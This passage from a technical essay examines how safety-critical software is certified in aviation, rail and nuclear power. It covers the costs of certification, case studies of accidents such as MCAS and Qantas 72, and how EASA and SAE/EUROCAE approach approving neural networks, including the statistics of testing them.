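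CLEARSY argues that safety then depends only on the controller, so nobody has to justify how the model works. If that is right, a supplier could try to get around the railway standard's NR mark by developing the controller to SIL 4 and arguing that the model itself needs only Basic Integrity, where the standard does not recommend against machine learning. The company says its proof of concept demonstrates the approach's reliability, but it gives no error rates.

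The geometric check should be good at catching one kind of mistake, where the model takes a fence or a shadow for a rail. Rails are a fixed distance apart, so an engineer who knows the camera's position can calculate how far apart they should appear at each point in the image. If one of the detected rails is really a fence or a shadow, the spacing will probably be wrong and the result will fail the check.

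But a person standing between the rails changes none of these measurements. The rails are still parallel and the right distance apart, so if the model fails to detect the person, its output can pass every rule CLEARSY lists. The rules can confirm that the model has found a railway track, but more is needed to show that the track is clear.

### Where a simple checker is not enough

The safety bag works because checking a route is much easier than running a station. To check whether a camera system has missed a person, the checker has to find people in images too, so it would probably need its own trained model. Nobody could plausibly call that model perfect, so Littlewood and Rushby's bound would no longer apply, and the supplier would again have to measure how often two unreliable channels fail together.

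A supplier might instead build a checker that detects objects without recognising them. A laser scanner would detect anything on the track, and a simple program would apply the brakes for any object above a certain size. This might detect most people, but the train would also brake for blown rubbish and overhanging branches. The supplier would avoid the difficulty of recognition but have to accept false alarms, which may be tolerable on a quiet line but not on a busy one.

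Even a perfect checker has to act in time. A train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 1 m/s² needs almost a kilometre to stop. If its sensors can detect a person only at 500 metres, the Simplex condition limits its speed to about 114 km/h, before allowing for detection delay. Railways accept that human drivers often cannot stop in time, but they might not accept this from a machine.

The backup must also have a safe state it can reach. A train usually only has to stop, but an aircraft has to land first, so its backup must be able to fly. Garmin's Autoland is one such backup, which chooses an airport, flies there and lands without a pilot. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation outside testing. It happened near Denver in December 2025, after a loss of cabin pressure, and the aircraft landed safely. According to SlashGear's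 *First Emergency 'Autoland'*, the pilots were wearing oxygen masks and ready to take over. A backup with these abilities is a substantial piece of software and is much harder to verify than a program that applies the brakes.

Damage to an aircraft is a further difficulty, because engineers calculate which states the backup can recover from for an intact aircraft. If part of a wing is missing, the monitor may pass control to a backup that can no longer fly the aircraft, or leave the complex controller in charge until it is too late to switch.

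## Counting what the restrictions cost and what they bought

A supplier who puts a certified monitor around an unverified component usually does so to save money. Verification requires programmers and reviewers to spend more hours on each line of code, and even small changes take a long time after approval. Part of the computer's capacity must stay idle so that every program can finish on time. Some useful products are never built because approval would cost more than customers would pay. Unlike the extra hours, this loss doesn't appear in company accounts.

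### Lines of code per day

The avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins once estimated what it would cost to certify a new generation of aircraft radios. Koopman (2018), in *Cost of highly safety critical software*, reproduced figures from that work for "industry experience" with DO-178B, the previous version of the standard:

| Software level | Lines of code per day | Days for 10,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
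| A | 3–12 | 1,333 |
| B | 8–20 | 714 |
| C | 15–40 | 364 |
| D | 25–64 | 225 |

The last column uses the middle of each range. On these figures, a line of code takes about six times as long at level A as at level D. Not all of this difference comes from the rules, because level A includes flight controls, which would be hard to write under any rules. The size of the increase also depends on the baseline. In Koopman's experience, a good team working on embedded software that is important but not life-critical writes up to 16 lines a day, which is close to the level B rate. Compared with that team, level A only doubles the effort.

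The rate nearly halves from level B to level A, although level A adds little more than MC/DC and extra independent checks. In *Correctness By Construction*, Amey (2002) repeated a common estimate that level A costs five times as much as non-critical software, and blamed much of the difference on test coverage.

One real project fits these figures well. Between June 2013 and December 2017, a Brazilian company developed about 170,000 lines of level A fly-by-wire software in 270,560 hours, or about 1.6 hours per line. At that rate, an eight-hour day produces five lines. Hand-written lines may have taken longer, because some of the code came from a qualified code generator. The company had used a standard cost model to plan for 1,257 person-months over two and a half years, but the work took 1,780 over four and a half. The engineers suspected that the model left out the reviews, coverage analysis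 and independent checks that DO-178C requires.

Consultants give much lower figures. *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification* (Hilderman, 2014) puts the increase due to DO-178B at 20% to 40%. In another Hilderman estimate, one of several collected by the engineering consultancy Solcept, going from level D to level B adds about 50%, while the Rockwell Collins rates imply that it triples the effort. Solcept thinks the Rockwell Collins steps are probably too large.

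Much of the disagreement may come from where companies start. *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, published by Hilderman's company Afuzion, reports that its data come from dozens of two-to-four-week reviews comparing a client's existing process with the standard. A client that already writes requirements and reviews its code has less to add. Afuzion sells help with certification, so it has an interest in making certification look affordable.

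Some of the cost of certification comes from factors other than the software rules. Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* reported that certification had for the first time cost Rockwell Collins more than developing its products. It attributed this to the difficulty of getting approval in several countries and the growing number of connections between cockpit systems.

### Changing a 5 to a 3

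In the earlier ground spoiler example, the software waits for five cycles of 20 ms before it accepts that the landing gear is compressed. Suppose flight tests show that the spoilers rise slightly too late, and the manufacturer wants to wait for only three cycles. A programmer can make the change by editing one digit. The team then has to do at least the following:

1. Find every requirement, routine and test that depends on the delay.
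2. Ask the safety engineers whether a shorter delay could let electrical noise raise the spoilers at the wrong time.
3. Revise the low-level requirement and have someone else review it.
4. Change the code and have someone else review it against the requirement.
5. Repeat the static analysis and confirm that the worst-case execution time (WCET) still holds.
6. Rewrite the tests around the new limit, so that two cycles must not count as compression and three must.
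7. Rebuild the program, then run the new tests and any others that the change could affect on the real computer.
8. Check structural coverage again wherever the code or tests have changed.
9. Update the trace links and configuration records, and show the regulator what changed.

Manufacturers seldom publish the hours for a change like this. Most of the work depends on how much evidence the change affects, so the Brazilian project's average of 1.6 hours per line can't be used to estimate it. If each step takes one person a day, changing the digit takes almost two working weeks, and airlines then have to load the new program into every aircraft.

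Manufacturers therefore save up small changes and release them together, which spreads the cost of testing but leaves known minor faults in service for longer. They can also design the software so that changes require less work, using partitions or, as in Darlington's redesign, proofs that cover a range of trip limits. Partitions and proofs both require extra work before anyone knows which changes will be needed.

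Idle processor capacity is easier to measure but harder to attribute to the rules. The Brazilian program could use no more than 70% of the processor's time when it reached certification. Some of that reserve protects deadlines, and some leaves room for future functions. An applicant who switches off three cores of a four-core chip leaves much more capacity idle.

### Safety equipment that small aircraft could not afford

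A company that makes equipment for light aircraft can't spread the cost of software over thousands of expensive aircraft, as an airliner manufacturer can. Suppose it wants to sell 500 autopilots with 20,000 lines of code each, and its engineers cost $150 an hour. At the middle Rockwell Collins rates, level A software would add $6,400 to the price of each autopilot, and level C software about $1,700. Many owners fly aircraft worth less than $100,000 and would go without the autopilot at the higher price.

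*Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) warned that excessive certification cost and delay could make flying less safe by holding back equipment that prevents accidents. The FAA had asked the team to find out whether it could make software approval cheaper without reducing safety. People at the first industry workshop raised more than 200 concerns, which the team condensed into 14 issues. One was that DO-178B left too little room for innovation. After a second workshop ranked the issues, the team pursued six, which included inconsistent decisions by different FAA offices but not the concern about innovation. Many of the companies' complaints therefore concerned how the FAA applied the rules.

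The FAA has relaxed its requirements for small aircraft in stages. Since 1999, its guidance has let the simplest single-engine aircraft meet a target of 10⁻⁶ catastrophic failures per hour instead of 10⁻⁹ and use level C software instead of level A. Most light aircraft accidents involve pilot error, so equipment that helps the pilot can prevent more accidents than its own failures cause, even if it fails more often than airliner equipment.

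In March 2016, the FAA issued a policy on non-required safety-enhancing equipment, meaning devices that no regulation requires and whose failure would have at most a minor effect. A typical example is an angle-of-attack indicator, which warns a pilot that the wing is close to stalling. A manufacturer may propose a simpler standard than DO-178C for such a device. The policy doesn't cover an autopilot that could put the aircraft into a dangerous dive.

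The FAA also rewrote Part 23, its certification rules for small aeroplanes, effective August 2017. The old rules often specified a particular design, whereas the new ones state the required safety result and let manufacturers achieve it by following industry standards that the FAA has accepted. AVweb reports that the agency has accepted an updated ASTM specification as a way to comply with 65 sections of Part 23. Manufacturers may still propose other methods.

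Cheaper equipment did follow. In 2016, for example, owners of common Cessna and Piper models gained permission to install an electronic attitude display that Dynon had designed for home-built aircraft. It's harder to show that these changes have saved lives. Pilots who buy optional safety equipment may already be more careful than others, and training and weather information have improved over the same period. But if such devices do prevent accidents, some pilots and passengers died because the devices used to be too expensive, and investigators would not have listed certification among the causes.

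### American reactors that stayed analogue

Most American reactors began operating in the 1970s and 1980s with analogue protection equipment. A US National Research Council committee reported in 1997 that this equipment was ageing and that uncertainty about licensing was discouraging plants from replacing it with digital systems. By then, some plants had installed digital equipment in part of their protection systems, but many others kept repairing their analogue equipment.

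Later applications did little to encourage other operators. Duke Energy withdrew its first application for new protection computers at Oconee, filed a second in January 2008, and received approval two years later. At Diablo Canyon, an application to replace an early digital system with a newer one took from October 2011 to December 2016. By then, the owner had announced plans to close the plant, so it would have had few years to recover the cost of the new equipment. Limerick's approval took more than three years.

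This delay probably cost money but did not cause deaths. Technicians have to test and adjust analogue channels by hand, and spare parts become scarce. A failed component can also shut down the reactor unnecessarily. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000 MW reactor loses nearly $1 million in electricity sales for each day it is shut down.

Other countries installed digital protection systems under comparable software standards, so the standards can't be the main reason for the delay. EDF began fitting computerised protection to its 1,300 MW reactors in France in the 1980s, and Sizewell B followed in the 1990s. But those were new plants, and designing a reactor around a digital system is easier than replacing an analogue one during a short refuelling stop. American operators also had financial reasons to wait, because cheap natural gas made it uncertain how long some plants would stay open.

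Uncertainty about approval added to these problems. A review that may take two years or five, and may end with a demand for a separate backup, is harder for an operator to budget for than a known number of tests. Much of this uncertainty concerned common-cause failure, and the policy that the NRC's commissioners approved in 2023 was partly meant to reduce that uncertainty.

### What makes railway signalling expensive

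Network Rail, which owns most of Britain's railway, has a programme called Target 190plus to cut the whole-life cost of signalling to £190,000 for each unit of equipment, such as a signal or a set of points. That is less than half of what it was paying when it set the target. The plan to put digital signalling on about 100 miles of the East Coast Main Line has a budget of £1.4 billion, or about £14 million a mile.

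Software approval accounts for only part of such sums. The East Coast budget also pays for equipment on the trains, a radio network and staff training, and engineers have to do much of the work at night or while the line is closed. Britain's rail regulator found in 2021 that Siemens and Alstom dominated the signalling market. A new supplier has to get its products approved and connect them to those companies' existing equipment, so the approval rules help keep competitors out. The weaker competition may raise prices by more than the direct cost of verification.

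Software can delay a railway for reasons that have little to do with certification rules, as it did on London's Elizabeth line. The line's central section opened in May 2022 instead of December 2018. The trains had to run on three signalling systems, and engineers needed much longer than planned to make the systems work together. Unfinished stations and the pandemic also contributed to the delay. Even without certification, the owner would have had to fix trains that lost contact with the signalling.

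Delays in installing signalling systems can kill people. In 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, the US Congress ordered railways to install positive train control, which brakes a train if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. The original deadline was the end of 2015, but the railways finished only in December 2020. In May 2015, a train derailed in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit, killing eight people. Investigators said positive train control would have prevented the accident. Problems with money, radio frequencies and making different companies' equipment work together caused most of the delay, and verifying the software caused a smaller part.

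### Lockheed's savings with SPARK

Restrictions can also reduce costs. When Lockheed modernised its Hercules transport aircraft as the C-130J in the 1990s, it wrote the software for the main mission computer in SPARK, which at the time excluded recursion and dynamic allocation. Amey lists the benefits that Lockheed claimed:

- The testing required for level A cost less than a fifth of the normal amount.
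- The code had a tenth of the usual number of faults for level A software.
- Productivity was four times that of earlier, comparable projects.
- Development cost half as much as typical software that is not safety-critical.

Amey uses a fault from early in the project to explain the savings. A function decided whether to sound an alarm, but on one path through the code it never set its result, so it returned whatever happened to be in memory. That value was usually right by chance. Engineers tested the function for a week without finding the cause. Then they converted it to SPARK and used the analyser to find the fault in 20 minutes.

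This mechanism is believable, but the figures are hard to reconcile. If testing normally takes half of a project's cost, reducing it to a fifth of its usual level lowers the total by 40%, so productivity less than doubles. Even if testing takes 80% of the cost, productivity rises only 2.8 times. The rest of the claimed fourfold gain would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the precise requirements tables and templates for repetitive code that Lockheed also used. If level A software normally costs five times as much as non-critical software, and Lockheed's cost half as much as non-critical software, then Lockheed saved 90% of the usual cost. The company must have measured its claims against different baselines. Amey worked for Praxis, which developed SPARK, and therefore had a commercial interest in these claims.

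The British Ministry of Defence also paid for an independent analysis of the aircraft's software. Amey reports that it found potentially dangerous errors in software already cleared to level A, and no significant difference in error rates between levels A and B. It also found that SPARK code had a tenth as many errors as ordinary Ada, which in turn had a tenth as many as C. If correct, these results are strong evidence for SPARK and against DO-178B.

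Daniels (2019), in *Thorough Test Suite?*, disputes what they show about DO-178B. He led one of the teams that did the analysis and spent six months at Lockheed writing part of the aircraft's safety case. He says his colleagues examined most of the software before it had been through DO-178B's verification, and counted every anomaly, down to spelling mistakes in documents. Daniels reports that the best program had four anomalies per thousand lines, while the worst C program had 500 because a supplier with no experience of safety-critical work had hired a single contractor to write it. The FAA's representative rejected that C program, so the aircraft never used it.

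Daniels wrote on a mailing list more than 20 years later, but he has direct knowledge and his explanation accounts for the extraordinary numbers. He agrees that the SPARK program had fewer anomalies than the average Ada program, and that Ada programs had fewer than C programs. But only one program was in SPARK, so we can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the team that used it. The C-130J is reasonable evidence that a restricted language can save money on testing, but it doesn't establish how much.

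### The airliner accident record

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) reported that nobody had ever ascribed a crash in passenger service to software error. By then, airliners with digital flight controls had been carrying passengers for more than 20 years.

This record is strong enough to support an estimate of the average failure rate. In one explanation of the 10⁻⁹ target, Rushby supposes that an aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures. If each failure has a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the rate for the whole aircraft is 10⁻⁷. A fleet has to fly only about 30 million hours without a crash from one of these failures to support that figure with 95% confidence, and the world's jet airliners fly more than that every year. But the calculation combines many different programs, so it gives an average and can't show that a particular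 function in a new aircraft meets 10⁻⁹.

Software has also made flying safer. According to Rushby, half of all aviation deaths used to occur in crashes where disoriented pilots flew sound aircraft into the ground. Warning systems that compare the aircraft's position with a terrain map have largely ended these crashes, and such systems would be impossible without software. Certification did not stop manufacturers from selling the warning systems, partly because the pilot remains in control if one fails, so their software doesn't need level A.

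Rushby concludes that DO-178B seems to work, but he lists several other possible reasons for the accident record: investigators study every accident thoroughly, airliners resemble one another and change slowly, and the few companies that build their systems have long experience and take safety seriously. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, find the argument from the accident record unconvincing, because careful developers might build safe software and also happen to follow the standard. Some participants at a workshop they organised thought the best teams would go on building acceptably safe software without any standard.

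### Accidents that began with the requirements

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both accidents began when a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was much too high. MCAS, a function Boeing had added to improve the aircraft's handling, responded by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down. When the pilots corrected this, MCAS pushed the nose down again a few seconds later.

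MCAS used only one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. Boeing had judged that a false activation in normal flight would be a major failure, not a catastrophic one, because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but did not properly reassess what would happen if it activated repeatedly. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) describes the issue as "not a coding error per se" and blames Boeing's safety culture, requirements and independent checking. The code could have passed every test in DO-178C, since it did what Boeing had specified. Boeing later changed the specification so that MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once for each event, and can't move the tail further than the pilots can counteract.

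Regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months. By 2020, Boeing put its costs at about $18.4 billion, including compensation and lost production. Stricter coding rules would not have prevented those costs, but the figure shows how expensive a grounded fleet can be. At $150 an hour, the Brazilian fly-by-wire software cost about $40 million to develop, compared with perhaps $7 million at level D. Even without counting lives, the extra $33 million is worth spending if it reduces the chance of a loss on Boeing's scale by one in 500.

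A mistake in how computers handled bad data caused a less deadly accident. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending brief false readings. To guard against such readings, the flight control computers responded to a sudden jump by using the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then accepting new readings again. But if another false reading was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, they treated it as real. This happened twice, and each time the computers pushed the nose down. The sudden dives injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the crew.

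The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found only this one case in more than 28 million hours of flying by A330s and the closely related A340s, which is far too rare for testing to reveal by chance. Having several computers did not help, because they all handled the readings in the same way. Someone might have found the mistake beforehand by asking what happens when two false readings arrive 1.2 seconds apart, or by using a tool that tries every possible timing.

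Railways have had similar failures. On the evening of 19 October 2017, a signalling computer for the Cambrian lines in Wales restarted automatically but did not reload its temporary speed restrictions, although the signallers' screen still showed them in force. The next morning, a train travelled at about 80 km/h through a 30 km/h restriction meant to give people at a level crossing enough warning of a train. Nobody was hurt, and staff discovered the problem only after a driver reported a fault with his display.

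Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that the supplier had not adequately specified the safety requirements for this part of the system, and that nobody had noticed this during design, testing and approval. Unlike MCAS, the signalling software malfunctioned, but the gap in the requirements let the fault go undetected. Either a requirement to compare the restrictions in the signalling computer with the official list after every restart, or a screen showing the restrictions the trains were actually receiving, could have caught it.

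Missing data also contributed to the crash of an Airbus A400M military transport near Seville in May 2015, which killed four of the six people on board. Someone had accidentally erased calibration data for three of its engines while installing software. Structural coverage would not have revealed the loss because the fault was not in the code.

### Why nobody has run the experiment

Ideally, researchers would measure how much the rules contribute to safety by having some teams develop flight controls under DO-178C and others develop the same controls without it, then comparing the crash rates. No regulator would allow this, and it would take too long anyway. Suppose one method led to one crash per 100 million flight hours and the other to two. An ordinary statistical test would need about 70 crashes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That many crashes would take more than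 four billion flight hours, or roughly 75 years of flying by all the world's jet airliners.

Graydon and Holloway describe other obstacles. Standards committees rarely define what it would mean for a standard to work. It could mean that the standard makes software safer, makes it more correct, or gives regulators a way to stop incompetent suppliers. Assessors apply the same standard differently, and companies keep their fault records confidential. Experiments with volunteers have to be short, and students writing small programs may not behave like engineers who spend four years on a flight control system.

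One proposal is to count faults instead of crashes and check whether software at higher levels contains fewer dangerous ones. The C-130J analysis appeared to find no difference between levels A and B, but if Daniels is right, most of that software had not yet gone through the work that distinguishes the two levels. A fair comparison would need every company to count faults in finished products the same way. It would also have to account for teams looking harder for faults in level A software, since they may report more even when fewer exist.

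The accidents above also provide some evidence that the restrictions work. If they do, the faults they target, such as memory exhaustion and missed deadlines, should rarely cause accidents, while wrong requirements should cause a larger share, and the accidents fit this pattern. They would also fit it if programmers rarely made dangerous coding mistakes in the first place, but the possible division by zero that Astrée found in an Airbus program counts against that explanation.

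Language rules such as the ban on recursion don't need accident statistics to justify them, because they make an analysis possible. Most of the documents, independent reviews and coverage targets have no such justification. They also account for much of the cost, so companies have more reason to collect evidence about them than about the language rules.

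## Getting a trained neural network approved for aircraft

A neural network is easy to certify in several respects, but it is hard to show that its weights are right. The weights are numbers that the network multiplies its inputs by before adding up the results and passing the sums through further layers of the same kind. A training program adjusts the weights until the outputs match a large set of examples. If engineers then freeze the model, it does the same number of multiplications for every input, so they can bound its execution time and memory fairly easily. It also needs no recursion or dynamic allocation, and its output is normally repeatable.

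### Where DO-178C stops working

This routine computes one layer of a network:

```c
for (int j = 0; j < M; j++) {
    float sum = bias[j];
    for (int i = 0; i < N; i++) {
        sum = sum + weight[j][i] * in[i];
    }
    out[j] = (sum > 0.0f) ? sum : 0.0f;
}
```

The only decision that depends on the input is in the last line, which replaces a negative sum with zero. An input image that makes one sum positive and another negative executes every statement and makes that decision evaluate to both true and false. Because the decision has only one condition, the same image also satisfies MC/DC, the strictest coverage requirement in aviation. One image would almost certainly still be enough if someone replaced all the weights with random numbers.

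Traceability fails similarly. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a planned standard for machine learning, explains that current certification relies on people designing software that other people can read, with source code that traces to functional requirements. Every line of the routine above traces to the requirement to compute a layer, but the network's behaviour comes from the array `weight`, and no single weight traces to an identifiable requirement. Bas Gouverneur, then chief executive of the Swiss company Daedalean, said in AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* that there are "too many parameters for a human to control and trace".

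An applicant could treat the network's weights as low-level requirements. Proving that the code implements them exactly would be easy, but the applicant would then have to show that a million numbers comply with a high-level requirement such as "detect other aircraft".

That requirement is itself incomplete. Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels are aircraft, so people label thousands of pictures instead. In doing so, they settle questions that the written requirement leaves open, such as whether a kite counts, or an aircraft half hidden by cloud. If they overlook gliders seen from the front, the network may learn to ignore those gliders. EASA (2026) accordingly tells other aviation authorities that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process. Aviation Today's *EASA awaits industry feedback* (2021) had already quoted the agency's view that assurance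 should shift to the data, the learning and the verification of that learning. EASA calls the planned activities that do this "learning assurance".

### Which designs EASA admits

EASA sorts AI systems by how much they do without a person. A Level 0 system processes information with no link to a decision. A Level 1 system, such as a detector that warns a pilot about other aircraft, assists a person. A Level 2 system takes decisions or actions under human oversight, and a Level 3 system operates with little or no real-time human intervention.

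The agency also distinguishes ways of learning. In supervised learning, every training example comes with the correct answer. Unsupervised learning looks for patterns in unlabelled data. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. EASA has admitted these methods, and the four levels, a few at a time:

| Document | Designs it covers | What it leaves for later |
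|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 1, December 2021 | Machine learning at Level 1 | Levels 2 and 3 |
| Concept Paper Issue 2, March 2024 | Frozen models at Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3, reinforcement learning, online learning |
| NPA 2025-07, November 2025 | Levels 1 and 2, with supervised or unsupervised learning | Level 3, and rules for each area of aviation |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 3, June 2026 | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI, in which people write the rules | Still a draft |

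The concept papers are not law, and EASA says the objectives in Issue 2 are not yet definitive guidance. They can still bind an applicant through a special condition, which is an extra requirement for projects whose technology the ordinary rules did not foresee. In *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for small aeroplanes containing a neural network, EASA asks the applicant to show compliance with every applicable objective in Issue 1. EASA's formal reason was that the existing rules for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover explainability or ethics. EASA confirmed in its AI Roadmap 2.0 (May 2023) that it was already applying the concept papers to certification projects in this way.

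EASA wrote NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal would turn the guidance into permanent specifications. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that comments on the first proposal closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by September. So a company that applies now still depends on conditions written for its own project.

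Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, as objecting to "black box" systems whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track. Taken literally, this objection would rule out most neural networks. EASA is less strict and asks for an explanation suited to the user and the risk.

Proposed Issue 3 goes much further than anything EASA has approved. EASA (2026) says its Level 3 applications could include operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August 2026.

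### The W-shaped process, step by step

Engineers often draw ordinary software development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. EASA and Daedalean added a second V for the learning process, which makes a W. In 2020, EASA described this W-shaped process as a key enabler for approving machine learning. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps and applies them to a camera system that detects other aircraft.

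The process starts with requirements for the whole system, which engineers then allocate to the trained part. The trained part's requirements include its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which it is approved to work. Suppose the detector may be used in daylight, with at least 5 km of visibility, below 10,000 feet. For each limit, the developer must collect data up to the limit, and the pilot or an onboard system must recognise when the flight has passed it. A clock and an altimeter are enough to check the daylight and altitude limits, but visibility is harder to check. AOPA reports that Daedalean's product tolerates some dirt, fog and rain, but gets worse as visibility falls. Somebody has to choose the level of visibility at which it is no longer good enough.

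Even inside the ODD, a picture may be unlike anything in the training data, such as a white paraglider over a snowfield. Cima and colleagues consider it essential to check that inputs fit the distribution identified during development, because otherwise the measured performance is weak evidence of how the network will handle them. A run-time monitor performs this check.

The next step is data management. Developers turn the ODD into a list of what the pictures must contain. If they divide five factors (say, distance, background, light, weather and type of aircraft) into five bands each, there are 3,125 combinations, and 100 pictures of each would make 312,500. They need separate sets of pictures for training, for comparing candidate models, and for the final test. They should split the data by flight, because neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, and a network trained on one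 frame and tested on the next may have memorised it. They also need to check the labels, because if one in a thousand is wrong, a test set of 460,000 pictures contains 460 wrong labels.

Before training, the developers decide how they will measure performance, which types of network they will try, how they will choose between them, and which computers and software they will use. The choice of measure affects safety. If 99% of frames contain no aircraft, a detector that never reports anything is right 99% of the time, even though it misses every aircraft.

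Developers then train a network, measure it on the comparison set, adjust the design and repeat. Once they settle on one model, they verify it on the test set. They report its failures to the safety engineers, who need to know how many aircraft the model misses and what kinds.

The test set loses its value if developers also use it to choose the model. Suppose they test 20 candidates on the same 1,000 pictures, and each candidate has a true error rate of 1%. If the candidates' mistakes are unrelated, there is about a 75% chance that at least one makes five or fewer errors. The developers would pick that one and report an error rate of 0.5% or less, although its true rate is 1%. Cima and colleagues accept that developers may evaluate several models on the test set but warn that they must control this carefully.

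In the next step, implementation, engineers convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer. To save memory and time, they may round each weight to one of 256 values. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, rounding changes each one by up to about 0.004. In a sum of a thousand inputs, each between 0 and 1, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is usually off by less than 0.2. But if the errors all have the same sign, the total can be off by almost 4. The converted model is in effect a new one, and Cima and colleagues consider it fundamental to understand how the conversion affects any performance guarantee.

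Engineers verify the trained model again on the target hardware. They check its execution time and memory use, as they would for any program, and also its accuracy. Many processors built for neural networks do additions in parallel, and if the order of the additions varies between runs, the rounding does too. A faint aircraft could then score just above the detection threshold in one run and just below it in the next. An applicant who needs repeatable output has to keep the order the same in every run.

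Finally, an independent check establishes that the developers used the data properly throughout and that the data match the requirements. The whole system then goes through ordinary verification.

All this restores coarse traceability from a requirement to a set of pictures and a test result, but it does much less to show that the network does nothing beyond what the requirements specify. A network has no separate routines that a reviewer could trace back to a requirement, so an unwanted response to a rare pattern may go unnoticed. EASA lists showing the absence of "unintended behaviour" among the challenges, and in practice applicants have to address it mostly by testing.

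### How many pictures the final test needs

The formula for failure-free testing applies to images as well as to hours. To show with 99% confidence that the error rate is at most 10⁻⁵ per image, the tester needs −ln(0.01)/10⁻⁵, or about 460,000, independent images without an error.

At 30 frames a second, a camera records 460,000 frames in a little over four hours, but those frames are far from independent. Suppose each encounter with another aircraft lasts 30 seconds, or 900 frames. If the network misses the aircraft in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of frames by

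1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of frames in each encounter and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same encounter. With m = 900 and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is about 450. The four hours of video are worth only about 1,000 independent images and support an error rate of about one in 220. A cautious tester would count each encounter as one image and collect 460,000 encounters. At 20 staged encounters per flight hour, that takes 23,000 hours of flying.

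The result would still be an average. Suppose 1% of encounters happen against a low sun, where the network misses one aircraft in 2,000, and it misses none in other conditions. Its average error rate is 5 × 10⁻⁶, which meets the target of 10⁻⁵, but its error rate in low sun is 50 times the target. To support the target rate separately for each of the 3,125 combinations above, the applicant would need more than 1.4 billion images. Simulation can produce that many, but then the applicant has to show that the network makes the same mistakes on simulated images as on real ones.

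At 30 images a second, an error rate of 10⁻⁵ per image still allows about one wrong image an hour. Aircraft systems therefore combine the detections from many frames into a track before they alert the pilot. Misses in successive frames are not independent, because a grey aircraft in front of a grey cloud is hard to see in all of them. If a network misses an aircraft in 10% of frames, the chance of missing it five times in a row is therefore higher than the 10⁻⁵ that independence would give. Separately written programs have the same problem. The safety case needs an error rate per encounter, and tests have to measure it directly.

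### Why theory does not remove the need for tests

A generalisation bound, from machine learning theory, appears to be an alternative. It is an upper limit on a model's error rate on new data, calculated using only the model's results on the training data, which developers already have in large amounts.

Call a model bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad model gets n independent images right with a probability of at most e^(−εn). If training could have produced any of H different models, the chance that at least one bad model gets all n images right is at most He^(−εn). Setting this equal to α gives the number of images needed:

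n = (ln H − ln α)/ε

When the developers choose the model before seeing the test images, H is 1, so ln H is zero and the formula reduces to the one for ordinary testing. When they use the training images instead, H has to count every setting of the weights that training could have reached. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^(32,000,000) possible settings, so ln H is about 22 million. With ε = 10⁻⁵, n is about 2.2 trillion images. If the developers have only a million images and the network gets them all right, the formula's upper bound on the error rate is about 2,200%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

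The formula is loose because it treats every setting as an equally serious possibility, while training tends to reach only a small, fairly well-behaved part of them. But training data alone cannot rule out the bad settings. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the pictures in standard training sets, and ordinary image networks learned to reproduce those labels perfectly. Such a network can have the same size and training score as a useful one, so any bound that depends only on those two quantities would be the same for both.

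Researchers have found tighter bounds by giving more weight to the solutions that training is likely to reach. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained an error bound of about 16% for a small network that recognised handwritten digits with an actual error rate near 3%. Most earlier bounds had exceeded 100%, so this was progress, but an applicant with a target of 0.001% could not use it.

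The formula also gives the number of extra images needed when developers reuse a test set. If they test 20 models on the same images and keep the best, ln H is about 3, and they need about 760,000 images instead of 460,000. This modest increase is enough only if they choose the 20 models before testing. If they redesign the network after each test to avoid the mistakes they saw, counting models no longer gives a valid bound, and they need new images.

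### The industry standard and the FAA's roadmap

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write many aviation standards, has worked on machine learning since 2019. Its main document, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to be used alongside DO-178C. It treats the trained models and the data processing they need as one "constituent", and the existing standards cover the rest of the system.

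The August 2025 draft allows few designs. The network must be trained by supervised learning, and training must finish before the system enters service. If the safety assessment requires an assurance level above C, the applicant cannot use the document. To use a network in a more critical function, a designer would have to arrange the system so that another component, such as a run-time monitor, is assigned the higher level.

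SAE International and EUROCAE say that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This departs from DO-178C, which sets no numerical failure rate for software, but there is little else to measure in a trained model. Stopping at level C is sensible because it limits the claims to ones that testing can check.

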